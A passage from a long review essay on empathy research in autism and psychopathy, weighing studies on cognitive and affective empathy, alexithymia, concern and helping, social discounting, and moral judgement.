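In autism research, the same trouble with labels has produced an apparent advantage. Song, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, pooled 51 studies with 2,095 autistic people and 2,869 controls. They separated cognitive empathy, concern and sharing, and distinguished questionnaires about how people usually respond from tasks that measured an immediate response. Confusingly, they called sharing "empathic accuracy", a term most researchers, including Burghart and colleagues, use for reading another person's feelings correctly.

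In the table, a negative value means that autistic people scored lower than controls.

| Component | Measure | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | Questionnaires | −1.03 | −1.20 to −0.86 |
| Cognitive empathy | Tasks | −0.62 | −0.77 to −0.47 |
| Emotion sharing | Questionnaires | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| Emotion sharing | Tasks | −0.22 | −0.55 to 0.10 |

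Autistic people score higher overall on these questionnaires, but this is very weak evidence that they share other people's emotions more than non-autistic people do. Of the 17 results behind that figure, 15 came from the personal-distress scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Song, Nie and colleagues defend using this scale on the grounds that sharing someone's suffering is usually distressing. That is true, but people can also panic in an emergency without sharing anyone's feelings. The other two results came from questionnaires that measured sharing more directly. One showed no difference, and in the other autistic people scored lower by *g* = 0.5.

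The tasks are more relevant, but they don't show that sharing is intact either. Song, Nie and colleagues describe it as intact, but the confidence interval includes a medium-sized deficit as well as no difference. The results ranged from a deficit of 2.0 to an advantage of 2.6. Some came from toddlers watching an adult pretend to be hurt and others from adults looking at pictures of pain. The difference tended to be smaller in older groups. Some of the classification is also debatable. Song, Nie and colleagues count the film task that Schwenck and colleagues gave to autistic boys as a measure of concern, although it is at least as close to sharing.

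Song, Nie and colleagues suggest that autistic people may do worse on tasks than on questionnaires because the tasks depend on taking in faces and social scenes. This agrees with Bird and Viding's view that autistic people have difficulty with the cues that lead someone to feel what another person feels.

More recent evidence also points to a small difference in affective empathy at most. A 2025 meta-analysis by Cusson, Meilleur, Bernhardt and Soulières in *Clinical Psychology Review* again divided empathy into three components instead of giving a single score, according to Autism Answers Back's *The Empathy Deficit Isn't Ours*. Psychology Today's *The Autism and Empathy Myth* concludes from the evidence that autistic people have clear difficulty with cognitive empathy but differ much less in affective empathy, and that the affective difference is no longer significant in high-quality studies.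 Questionnaires that give one overall score exaggerate the gap because they also ask about social skills and ways of communicating. Autistic people also vary more than non-autistic people do, so the average describes many of them poorly.

Kimmig and colleagues tested Bird and Viding's explanation more directly by using short written descriptions of emotional situations instead of faces and voices. In the study, 34 autistic adults and 33 controls rated how good or bad they would feel in each situation (a measure of their own emotional reactivity), how a friend or a stranger would feel in it (cognitive empathy), and how they themselves felt when they imagined that person in it (affective empathy).

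The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average ratings of 82 other non-autistic people. People scored high if their ratings rose and fell with the average from one situation to the next. Autistic participants scored lower on both kinds of empathy, for friends as well as strangers, and the gap did not differ significantly between the two kinds (p = .058). They also scored lower on their own reactivity. Statistically, the difference in reactivity accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the difference in each kind of empathy, and the remaining differences were not significant.

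Written descriptions didn't close the gap, which suggests that missing cues are not the whole explanation. Kimmig and colleagues conclude that autistic people may understand social situations differently or have different emotional reactions to them. That would also fit Bird and Viding's model, which includes a system for working out how people feel in a given situation.

This is hard to interpret, however, because the scoring measures how closely a person's feelings follow those of non-autistic people. An autistic man who would hate a surprise party, and feels a little sick on behalf of a friend who gets one, loses marks for both ratings even if the friend hates surprise parties too. Kimmig and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the analysis with autistic people's average ratings as the standard. The groups still differed in how consistently their feelings followed the standard.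 But the size of their empathic responses no longer differed significantly, although autistic participants still reacted less strongly when they imagined the situations happening to themselves. Autistic people's feelings for others may be less predictable rather than weaker.

The same scoring could also produce much of the link with reactivity, because all three scores come from ratings of the same kind of situation, checked against the same standard. Anyone who finds the situations hard to picture or uses the scale unusually will score low on all three.

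Researchers have paid less attention to the last step, recognising whose feeling it is. In 2016 Ferdinand Hoffmann and colleagues asked autistic adults to judge another person's feelings while they were feeling something different themselves. The autistic adults were no more biased by their own feelings than non-autistic adults were. This is one piece of evidence against the idea that autistic adults generally confuse other people's feelings with their own.

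### Alexithymia

Kimmig and colleagues' results raise the possibility that reduced sharing of others' feelings starts with how a person experiences their own. People with alexithymia may know something is wrong but be unable to say whether they are sad, anxious or hungry. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found that about 50 per cent of autistic people had alexithymia, compared with about 5 per cent of non-autistic people.

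Someone who can't tell when they are sad themselves will struggle to notice when another person's sadness has affected them. Bird and colleagues therefore proposed that alexithymia, not autism, causes the emotional difficulties that researchers find in some autistic people. If they are right, a study will find reduced sharing only if it happens to recruit many autistic people with alexithymia. That would partly explain why task results vary so much.

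In 2010 Bird and colleagues scanned 18 autistic adults and 18 controls while a person close to them received painful electric shocks. In both groups, the anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of one's own feelings, responded less to the other person's pain in participants with more alexithymia. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference to this response.

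Other studies support the idea. In 2018, Cari-lène Mul and colleagues compared 26 autistic adults with 26 controls and found that the autistic adults with alexithymia reported less cognitive and affective empathy than those without it. The independent link that Lockwood and colleagues found between alexithymia and weaker sharing of others' feelings also supports it.

However, in 2019 Punit Shah and colleagues found that autistic traits predicted self-reported empathy in the general population better than alexithymia did. This is partly to be expected, because questionnaires on autistic traits and on empathy cover some of the same social difficulties. Self-reported empathy also usually includes perspective-taking, which the alexithymia proposal was not mainly meant to explain. Still, the finding shows that alexithymia can't account for every difference in empathy between people with more and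 fewer autistic traits.

Alexithymia is also hard to measure. The most widely used test, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, asks people to report how well they know their own feelings, but someone with very little insight may not realize how little they have. It is also unclear whether alexithymia weakens the shared feeling itself or only the person's awareness of it, since a weaker response in the insula could mean either. If it only reduces awareness, people who give low ratings of shared emotion would be underreporting a normal response.

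Autism may itself cause alexithymia by making it harder to learn what one's own feelings are, perhaps because conversations about them go badly in childhood. If so, alexithymia is one of the ways in which autism affects empathy, and controlling for it would underestimate autism's effect. Studies that measure both in adults at a single point in time can't show whether alexithymia is separate from autism or a consequence of it.

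Alexithymia is linked to psychopathic traits as well as to autism. Among the 515 adults whom Campos, Rocha and Barbosa surveyed online, those with more alexithymia scored lower on boldness but higher on all the other psychopathic traits. When the analysis accounted for alexithymia, meanness was still associated with lower affective and cognitive empathy, and boldness with lower affective but higher cognitive empathy. Alexithymia may therefore be part of why some people with psychopathic traits share others' feelings less, but it doesn't explain why callous people say they are unmoved.

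### Shared pleasure and shared distress

Most of these experiments tested whether people share another person's pain, fear or sadness. Blair's account gives a reason to expect people with psychopathy to have the most difficulty sharing these emotions, because a victim's distress normally stops an aggressor. If so, they might still enjoy a friend's good news as much as anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that people with psychopathic traits have difficulty sharing positive emotions as well as distress. In 2017 Elizabeth O'Nions and colleagues played recordings of laughter, a sign of pleasure and affiliation, to boys aged 11 to 16. Boys with disruptive behaviour and high callous-unemotional traits said they felt less like joining in than boys without behaviour problems did, and their brains responded less in the anterior insula and in a region that prepares movements. In a 2012 meta-analysis,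 Amy Dawel and colleagues similarly found that people with psychopathic traits were worse at recognising both positive and negative emotions.

Researchers have proposed that autistic people share pleasant and unpleasant feelings to different degrees, but they disagree about how. In 2014, Monica Mazza and colleagues gave the Multifaceted Empathy Test to a small group of autistic adolescents, who reported less emotional empathy than controls for people with negative emotions but not for people with positive ones. In 2021, Julia Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues used a version of the same test with 184 children and adults, 83 of them autistic. How strongly participants resonated with a face depended less on whether it was positive or negative in the autistic group than in the non-autistic group. Many older studies could have missed such a difference because they averaged over all the emotions or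 used only negative pictures.

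## Caring about others and helping them

Sharing someone's feelings does not determine how a person will respond. A father may share his toddler's fear of a blood test so strongly that he has to leave the room, while a nurse who isn't frightened stays to help.

Training can also separate concern for others from sharing their feelings. In a 2014 study, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues taught people to share others' suffering, and then taught the same people compassion, a warm and kind attitude towards those who suffer. Videos of suffering made the participants feel worse after the first course, but after the second they felt less bad and reported more positive feelings. This suggests that concern is not just a stronger form of shared feeling, since the second course would then have made the videos harder to watch. However, the participants knew what each course was supposed to teach,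 which may have influenced their reports.

Personal distress may make it harder to recognise other people's emotions. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) report in *Two facets of affective empathy* that people prone to personal distress are worse at this, while people inclined to feel concern for others are better at it.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson wanted to know whether people ever help purely for another person's sake. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a helper may only want to relieve their own discomfort. Batson therefore let people relieve it by leaving instead. If leaving is easy, people who only want relief should leave, because it works as well as helping and takes less effort, but leaving does not achieve what people want if their goal is for the other person to be better off.

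In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), 44 female students watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine, who was acting, looked very uncomfortable and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of shocks. The researchers then offered each participant the chance to take the remaining shocks herself. Half the participants knew they would have to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could easily escape. The other half expected to watch all ten unless they took Elaine's place. To vary how concerned participants felt for Elaine, the researchers told some that her values and interests were similar to theirs, and others that they were very different.

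In a second experiment, every participant took a placebo pill. The researchers told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so that they would attribute any tenderness to the pill and interpret the rest of their reaction to Elaine as distress. They told the others that it would make them uneasy, so that they would attribute their distress to the pill and interpret the rest as concern.

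Miho Toi and Batson used a gentler situation in 1982. Students heard an interview with "Carol", who had broken both legs and needed someone to go through lecture notes with her. Some tried to imagine how Carol felt, while others focused on the facts. Escape was hard if Carol would soon return to the participant's class, and easy if she would study at home.

| Experiment | Main response to the person in need | Helped when escape was easy | Helped when escape was hard |
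|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, similar or different values | Little concern | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine, similar or different values | Concern | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine, inactive pill | Distress | 33% | 75% |
| Elaine, inactive pill | Concern | 83% | 58% |
| Carol | Little concern | 33% | 76% |
| Carol | Concern | 71% | 81% |

People who felt concern mostly helped whether or not they could get away, while those who felt little concern helped mostly when they couldn't. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments of this kind.

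The experiments with Elaine were small, with 11 or 12 women in each condition. In the first, when escape was easy, 10 of the 11 women who felt concern helped, compared with 2 of the 11 who felt little, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ .002). The drop from 83 to 58 per cent in the second is odd, because neither theory predicts that people who feel concern will help less when they can't leave, but it is a difference of only three women.

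The more serious objection is that people may keep thinking about Elaine after they leave the room. A woman who felt sorry for her might take the shocks because she expected to feel guilty all evening if she didn't. Batson's group tested several such explanations. According to Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), the results counted against several of them, including the ideas that people help to escape unpleasant arousal, social disapproval, guilt or shame. In the experiments on guilt, people who felt concern still helped when the researchers gave them a good excuse not to.

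Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people help those they feel at one with, so that helping the other person is partly helping themselves. When the researchers asked people how far they would go to help a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, concern no longer predicted the answers once the analysis accounted for this sense of oneness. However, the situations were imaginary, and closeness to a relative may be one of the things that produce concern. Batson's group replied the same year with experiments in which concern increased helping without making people feel merged with the person they helped.

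*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) concludes that people have several motives for helping, one of which is truly altruistic. Someone who is upset by suffering but feels little concern may help only when they cannot easily escape the situation. This difference from people who feel more concern matters for psychopathy and autism, whether or not the paper is right about motives.

A 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues found that people told to stay objective felt less concern than people given no instruction, but people told to imagine the other person's feelings did not feel significantly more. Experiments like Carol's may therefore show what happens when people hold back concern they would otherwise feel. *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior* (Lönnqvist and Walkowitz, 2018) found that inducing empathy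 made no difference in a game in which one player decides how to split real money with another. People may base the split on what they think is fair, whatever they feel.

### Sharing or concern

Batson's experiments compared concern, which he called "empathy", with personal distress. They therefore don't show whether people who share others' feelings are more likely to help.

Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, measured concern separately from sharing other people's emotions. They wrote a new questionnaire, the Empathy Index, with one scale for catching other people's emotions and another for catching behaviour such as yawning. Participants also completed a measure of concern and did tasks in which they could cooperate or give. Concern predicted helpful behaviour, while sharing emotions either didn't predict it or predicted less of it.

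This is good evidence that concern matters more than sharing, but sharing might still have an indirect effect, since shared sadness might make a man concerned, which might then lead him to help. That effect would be large only if sharing and concern were closely linked, and in Jordan and colleagues' data the link was weak.

That weak link may be an average of two very different ones. Murphy, Costello and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Is Empathic Contagion Helpful or Harmful?*, gave the Empathy Index to 389 adults and found that its statements did not group together as Jordan and colleagues had proposed. People who said they caught others' pleasant emotions also reported much more caring, closer attachments and less meanness. People who said they caught unpleasant emotions reported no more caring, but more emotional distress and more features of personality disorders. Cheerful, sociable people may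 give flattering answers to all such questions, and Murphy and colleagues did not test whether participants actually helped anyone.

Some evidence also links sharing others' distress to unusual generosity. In 2018 Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues scanned 25 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and a comparison group of 27. The anterior insula's responses to a stranger's pain and to the person's own pain were more alike in the donors than in the comparison group. Donors are rare and may have many other unusual traits, so this doesn't show that sharing distress made them donate. But it does make it hard to argue that sharing distress generally hinders helping. Helping may depend on whether a person can bear the shared feeling long enough to act.

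### Psychopathic traits and concern

On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, psychopathy correlates at about −0.29 with empathic concern, −0.22 with perspective-taking and −0.14 with personal distress. People high in psychopathy thus tend to report less concern for others who are suffering and less distress at seeing them suffer. A total psychopathy score does not show which psychopathic traits account for these correlations.

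Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards, at the Australian National University, measured different psychopathic traits and different parts of empathy separately. Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* that 300 adults with an average age of about 20 completed an expanded Levenson scale, which scores egocentricity, callousness and antisociality separately. They also completed the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy and the empathic-concern scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Goodhew and Edwards analysed cognitive empathy, affective empathy and empathic concern together to see what each contributed.

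| Trait | Independently associated with | Variation explained by the three empathy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentricity | Lower concern | Not given by Petrova |
| Callousness | Much lower emotion sharing and lower concern | 58% |
| Antisociality | Lower perspective-taking | 8% |

The result for antisociality agrees with Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which antisocial groups had more trouble with cognitive than affective empathy. The result for callousness differs from Brazil and colleagues' finding that sharing had no independent link with psychopathic traits. A link limited to callousness could easily go undetected in a broader score.

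An explained share of 58 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, which is remarkably high for two personality questionnaires. Petrova takes it to suggest that a lack of empathy is a central defining feature of callousness, which is true partly because psychologists define callousness that way. *Levenson 精神病态自评量表-简体中文版* (Shou, Sellbom and Han, 2016), a Chinese version of the original scale, lists its statements in English. They include feeling bad about causing someone emotional pain and making a point of not hurting others. People who disagree with these statements get higher psychopathy scores, so to some extent both questionnaires measure caring.

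The figure of 8 per cent is less open to this objection, because antisociality scales are about losing one's temper and getting into trouble. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. Most of what makes people antisocial therefore seems to have little to do with how empathic they say they are.

The overlap can't easily explain every part of the pattern, such as why egocentricity was linked to concern but not to sharing. But the study relied entirely on self-reports from mostly young people, and a better test would measure what people give up for someone else.

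### Giving and effort

Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, measured how quickly people's generosity falls as the recipient becomes less close to them. They compared 427 controls with 288 adults who scored in the top 5 per cent for their gender on a psychopathy questionnaire.

Participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and named real people for seven of the places. For each of the seven, they repeatedly chose between splitting $150 equally with that person and keeping a sum for themselves that varied from $155 down to $75. Someone who chose the split over $155 gave up $80 so that the other person could have $75. The amount at which a participant switched from keeping to sharing showed how much they would give up for that person.

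The amounts fall along a curve:

v = V₀ ÷ (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a participant will give up, V₀ the amount at no social distance, N the other person's place on the list, and k how steeply generosity falls. Suppose V₀ is $80. For the person at number 20, someone with a k of 0.05 would give up $40, and someone with a k of 0.25 about $13. Nero and colleagues found roughly this fivefold difference in k between the groups after adjusting for age, gender, income and reasoning ability, if they used natural logarithms, as is usual.

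Before those adjustments, the groups differed by *d* = 0.91. If scores follow a bell curve, about 82 per cent of the controls lost generosity more slowly than the average person high in psychopathy. Across everyone, psychopathy correlated at 0.43 with how steeply generosity fell. When Nero and colleagues analysed meanness, boldness and disinhibition together, only meanness predicted steepness. Earlier research had found that generosity falls unusually slowly in people who have given a kidney to a stranger.

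This is stronger evidence of low concern than a questionnaire that merely includes statements about caring. But the money was imaginary, so people who wanted to seem ruthless could do so without losing any real money. Most of the high-psychopathy group had found the study through a website about psychopathy, which may attract people who already think of themselves as cold. The group was also about nine years younger on average than the controls. Trained raters interviewed 44 of its members using a shorter version of the Psychopathy Checklist, and the average score was 14.3, below the threshold of 18 that clinicians have sometimes used.

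Performance on the task also explains very little of the harm that people high in psychopathy do. Steeper discounting accounted for only about 4 per cent of the difference between the groups in antisocial behaviour, and for no significant share when Nero and colleagues treated psychopathy as a matter of degree. This is consistent with the 8 per cent in Goodhew and Edwards's study. A person may place little value on others and still stay out of trouble, perhaps because getting into trouble would be inconvenient for them.

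*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* tested helping with effort instead of money. Participants could rest or click a series of boxes to earn a real reward, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They worked less for the stranger, and the gap widened as the work got harder. People who were more emotionally responsive tended to help more. Even ordinary volunteers lose some concern for others when helping takes more effort, so a lack of effort for strangers isn't in itself a sign of psychopathy.

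Some people say they enjoy cruelty, which goes beyond a lack of concern for others. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) surveyed 505 people about what they enjoy in company. Those with more psychopathic traits reported more enjoyment from treating others callously and less from positive social contact. A scale that runs only from no concern to a lot of concern can't distinguish people who enjoy cruelty from those who are indifferent to a victim's distress.

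### Low concern and high distress in autism

Autistic people also tend to report less concern, but the rest of their pattern is different. *Distinct Empathy Profiles in Autism and Social Anxiety* (Tikochinsky, Ben-Itzchak and Zukerman, 2025) compared 34 autistic students, 38 with high social anxiety and 33 controls. The autistic students reported less concern than both other groups and less perspective-taking than the controls. Both the autistic and the socially anxious students reported more personal distress than the controls. The three groups scored about the same on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test.

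Tikochinsky and colleagues divided each student's personal-distress score by their concern score. Both scales run from 0 to 28, so a student with 15 for distress and 20 for concern has a ratio of 0.75. A threshold of 0.83 identified autistic students fairly well, but it also picked out a fair number of socially anxious ones. Dolan (2025) reports in *Autistic individuals and those with social anxiety differ* that autistic students with a higher ratio tended to have more autistic traits and more anxiety.

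Like people high in psychopathy, these autistic students reported low concern, but they reported high distress, whereas people high in psychopathy report low distress. Two boys, one from each group, might seem equally uncaring if a school gave them only the concern scale.

The distress scores are hard to interpret, though, because anxiety alone may lead people to agree with the statements about emergencies. Dolan notes that about three-quarters of the autistic students also scored high for social anxiety. Tikochinsky and colleagues ran further analyses to allow for this, but they had too few non-anxious autistic students to fully separate the effects of autism from those of anxiety.

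### Less care, or too much distress

Autistic people may report less concern for others on a questionnaire because they care less. Alternatively, they may care as much as other people but get overwhelmed, or have feelings that don't match the questionnaire's statements.

The best evidence that overload isn't the whole explanation comes from Tikochinsky and colleagues' anxious students, who were also more distressed than controls but did not report less concern. Distress alone therefore doesn't seem to reduce concern scores, although more severe distress still might, and the autistic group had the highest ratio.

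Researchers have used staged accidents to test whether other people's distress overwhelms autistic children. In a 1992 experiment, Marian Sigman and colleagues had an adult pretend to hit her finger with a toy hammer. Autistic children looked at her less than other children did and were more likely to keep playing. A child might do this out of indifference, because they hadn't noticed her distress, or because looking was too unpleasant. In 1998 a related team measured heart rates during a similar scene and did not find the rise in autistic children that would suggest they were overwhelmed.

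By contrast, a 2014 study by Yang-Teng Fan and colleagues found that autistic people had a stronger early brain response than non-autistic people to pictures of painful injuries. When the injury was deliberate, though, the autistic participants responded less in a brain region involved in understanding other people. Fan and colleagues interpreted this as heightened arousal combined with poorer social understanding. But their participants were older than those in the staged accidents, and they were looking at pictures rather than at a person who might expect something from them. On this evidence, overload is plausible for some autistic people but not proven for autistic children in general.

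The low scores may also be due to the questionnaire's wording. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* describes the concern scale as a measure of sympathy and compassion. Its statements are all about feelings such as tenderness, not about what a person does for others. A woman with alexithymia might drive a sick neighbour to hospital every week and honestly answer that she isn't especially tender. The scale also gives higher scores to people who like describing themselves in warm terms, a preference that is partly a matter of social style.

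The few experiments on helping when the task is simple and nobody is crying mostly don't show that autistic people help less. If they cared less, they should help less in these situations too. In 2008 Kristin Liebal and colleagues tested whether young autistic children and children with developmental delay would help an adult who was having trouble with a simple task. Both groups helped. The autistic children had more difficulty than the other group with games that required cooperation, and made fewer attempts to bring the adult back when she stopped playing. They seemed to understand what she needed more easily than how to keep a shared activity going.

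In 2011 Keise Izuma and colleagues let adults decide whether to give money to charity, either alone or with someone watching. Non-autistic people gave more when watched, but autistic people did not. This means non-autistic people give partly to impress others, so someone who judges concern by what people do in company will tend to underestimate how much autistic people care.

In a 2024 social-discounting study by Paul Forbes and colleagues, autistic adults were about as generous as non-autistic adults to the people closest to them and more generous to people they weren't close to. Nero and colleagues found the reverse in people high in psychopathy, whose generosity fell unusually fast as recipients became less close. This is the clearest contrast between the two conditions in what people do for others. But it again comes from separate studies with different participants, and an autistic adult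 who splits money equally with a stranger may be following a rule about fairness more than feeling for the stranger.

Caring may also depend on recognising that someone needs help. *Empathy in autistic people* describes an example from Uta Frith, in which an autistic person who had once gone hungry felt for a community without food after reading about it. The person knew what the problem was from reading about it, and could feel for the community because they had been hungry themselves. A subtle cue, such as a friend's smile coming late, doesn't make the problem clear or bring a similar experience to mind.

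Low concern scores in autism probably reflect anxiety, alexithymia and the wording of the scale more than indifference. The behavioural studies are small, and some may measure fairness or obedience to an adult. They are still stronger evidence than self-descriptions, because an indifferent person has little reason to give money to a stranger when nobody is watching.

### How well concern predicts helping

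Concern predicts helping better than either sharing another person's feelings or personal distress. In 2015, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people give up their own money to spare someone else painful shocks. In this small study, people who scored higher on concern gave up more, while personal-distress scores did not predict how much they gave up. Together with Batson's experiments and Jordan and colleagues' results, this is fairly strong evidence that concern is the better predictor.

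The effect of concern on helping appears modest. In 2020 Isabel Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies of personality and behaviour in games where players can share, trust or cheat. The correlations between personality traits and helpful behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites this meta-analysis as ranking psychopathy among the strongest negative predictors. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so even if concern predicts behaviour as well as the best of these traits, it leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. Nero and colleagues' larger correlation of 0.43 comes from a study that compared extreme groups and used imaginary money.

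Perspective-taking seems to matter mainly because it helps people recognize that someone needs help. It is less clear what best predicts concern for others. The strongest candidate is sharing other people's pleasure, but the only evidence for this comes from Murphy and colleagues' questionnaires.

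## Judging right and wrong

A person may care little about others and still know that hurting them is wrong, but psychologists have long doubted that people with psychopathy know this. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared the condition to colour blindness, as Sackris recounts in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top light means stop without seeing red, and Cleckley thought people with psychopathy used moral words in much the same way.

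Autistic people have no such reputation, but if moral judgement depends on working out what someone meant to do, they should have trouble with it too. Some moral questions depend on this more than others. A child can see that pulling hair is worse than wearing pyjamas to school without knowing much about anyone's mind, but it is hard to decide how much to blame someone for an accident without considering what they believed.

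### Moral wrongs and broken conventions

Psychologists call pulling another child's hair a moral transgression and wearing pyjamas to school a conventional one. In the standard test, a researcher asks whether each act is all right, how bad it is and why, and then whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually say that permission makes the pyjamas fine but not the hair-pulling. *Psychopaths and blame* describes the wrongness of moral transgressions as "authority-independent", because nobody in charge can make them acceptable.

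Blair's account of distress and aggression predicts that people with psychopathy will fail this test, because a boy who has never felt bad when others cried has no reason to treat hair-pulling differently from breaking a convention. In 1995 Blair gave the test to 10 imprisoned men with psychopathy and a control group. He expected the men with psychopathy to say that hurting people would be fine with permission. Instead, they said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. They were also less likely than the control group to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

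The men were held in a psychiatric institution, so they may have called everything wrong in order to look reformed. Someone who does that fails the test even if he can see the difference. One of the best-known findings about psychopathy is also based on just six people, because, as Sackris points out, only six of the 10 men failed to draw the distinction as the control group did.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked which ones, so the men could not simply call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men did, although some facets of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. A study of this size has about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only slightly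 better than an even chance of detecting one of 0.2. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people with psychopathy cannot tell right from wrong, but only weak evidence against the idea that they find it slightly harder than others do.

Sackris overstates the case in writing that every later attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed, because two of the five studies cited did not repeat the test. One measured skin conductance, and the other used dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In 1997, Blair also found a weaker distinction in children with psychopathic tendencies. But the larger and better-controlled study found no link with total psychopathy, and it deserves more weight than Blair's original finding in 10 men.

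Studies have consistently found, from the start, that autistic children can tell moral from conventional transgressions. Blair found in 1996 that they could do so whether or not they passed false-belief tests. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, pointed out that children could pass Blair's test without making a moral judgement. Stories about moral transgressions usually include someone crying and stories about conventional ones don't, so a child who calls an act bad whenever it makes someone cry would pass.

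They therefore added a story in which James and Tammy each have a biscuit. James wants both. Tammy eats her own, which the teacher has said is allowed, and James bursts into tears. Children who react only to crying should say that Tammy did something bad. The story was given to 17 autistic children, who were about twelve on average and had nearly all failed false-belief tests, and to 15 typically developing preschoolers. Both groups mostly thought it was fine for Tammy to eat her biscuit.

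The children also answered the usual questions about pyjamas and hair-pulling, on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (all right). Once the teacher allowed the acts, both groups gave the pyjamas an average of 0.0 and hair-pulling −0.41. Permission should affect judgments about a convention more than judgments about a moral rule, but Leslie and colleagues did not find a significant difference of this kind (p = .2). They didn't find one in the preschoolers either, so the likely reason is that the test was short and had few stories. Only seven of the autistic children heard the second set.

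In a separate experiment with 19 autistic children, Leslie and colleagues found almost no correlation between false-belief scores and judgements of hitting and sharing (*r* = 0.06). With so few children, even a correlation of 0.4 would usually have gone undetected. The better evidence is that children who failed the false-belief test still judged the acts much as four- and five-year-olds did. Basic moral judgement evidently doesn't require the kind of perspective-taking that the test measures.

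Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues (2011) report in *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders* that autistic adults distinguished moral from conventional transgressions on all the usual questions, but had trouble explaining that an act was wrong because of what it did to the victim. They also rated breaches of convention as more serious than non-autistic adults did, and rated disgusting acts as no less serious than moral wrongs. Those who had more difficulty taking another person's perspective tended to give the higher seriousness ratings.

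Some autistic people treat conventions strictly and say little about victims, much like the psychopathic offenders Blair studied, but the causes probably differ. An autistic woman may take rules seriously because they make other people predictable, while a prisoner may be trying to impress a psychologist. *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* suggests that when autistic boys do have trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention, callous traits may be the reason.

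The test also probably measures moral knowledge less well than psychologists once assumed. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about harmful acts outside the playground. Many thought it wrong for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor today but not three hundred years ago, when whipping was normal. If ordinary adults let custom excuse serious harm, a person who does so in a test doesn't necessarily lack a moral sense.

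### Intentions and outcomes

Suppose Grace and a friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace pours coffee, the friend asks for sugar, and Grace adds white powder from a container labelled "sugar". The powder is a poison that a scientist left behind, and the friend dies.

Most people think Grace did something at least slightly wrong, even though she meant no harm. They seem to weigh the death, which is upsetting, against Grace's belief that the powder was sugar, which they have to keep in mind despite knowing it was poison. Psychologists vary the label and the contents separately to see how much weight people give to her belief and the outcome. If the powder is labeled "toxic" but is actually sugar, Grace has tried to kill someone and failed.

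The standard claim predicts that autistic people will blame Grace more than most people do, because they are horrified by the death but have trouble keeping in mind what she believed. It predicts that people with psychopathy will blame her less, because they know what she believed but aren't troubled by the death.

In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) tested the first prediction with 13 autistic adults and 15 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults had an average IQ of 120 and did about as well as the non-autistic adults on false-belief stories. Both groups then read 24 stories like the one about Grace and rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible).

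The autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly than the non-autistic adults did, and the difference was large (*d* ≈ 1.1). The non-autistic adults rated accidents as clearly more permissible than failed attempts to harm, while the autistic adults did not reliably distinguish the two. The groups did not differ significantly on failed attempts, deliberate harm or harmless acts. Moran and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults gave too little weight to innocent intentions.

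It is less certain that the difference is specific to accidents. Moran and colleagues report an interaction between group and intention, which combines accidents with harmless acts instead of comparing them. Across both kinds of story, autistic adults gave innocent agents an average rating of 4.59, and non-autistic adults 5.54.

The autistic adults were not lenient when Grace tried to poison her friend and nothing happened, even though someone who gives too little weight to intentions should be. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* explains moral judgement through emotional arousal, perspective-taking and self-control. It predicts that autistic people will have difficulty with both harmful and harmless intentions, but acknowledges that the evidence only partly supports this. Perhaps a harmful intention is easy to keep in mind when there is no outcome as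 vivid as a death to distract from it.

The autistic adults might also have understood Grace and thought her careless. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that their stories have no correct answers, and ask whether it is reasonable to assume that white powder in a chemical plant is sugar. Someone who thinks this is unreasonable will blame Grace for not checking. Without a separate question about carelessness, researchers cannot tell a strict view of precautions from trouble with perspective-taking.

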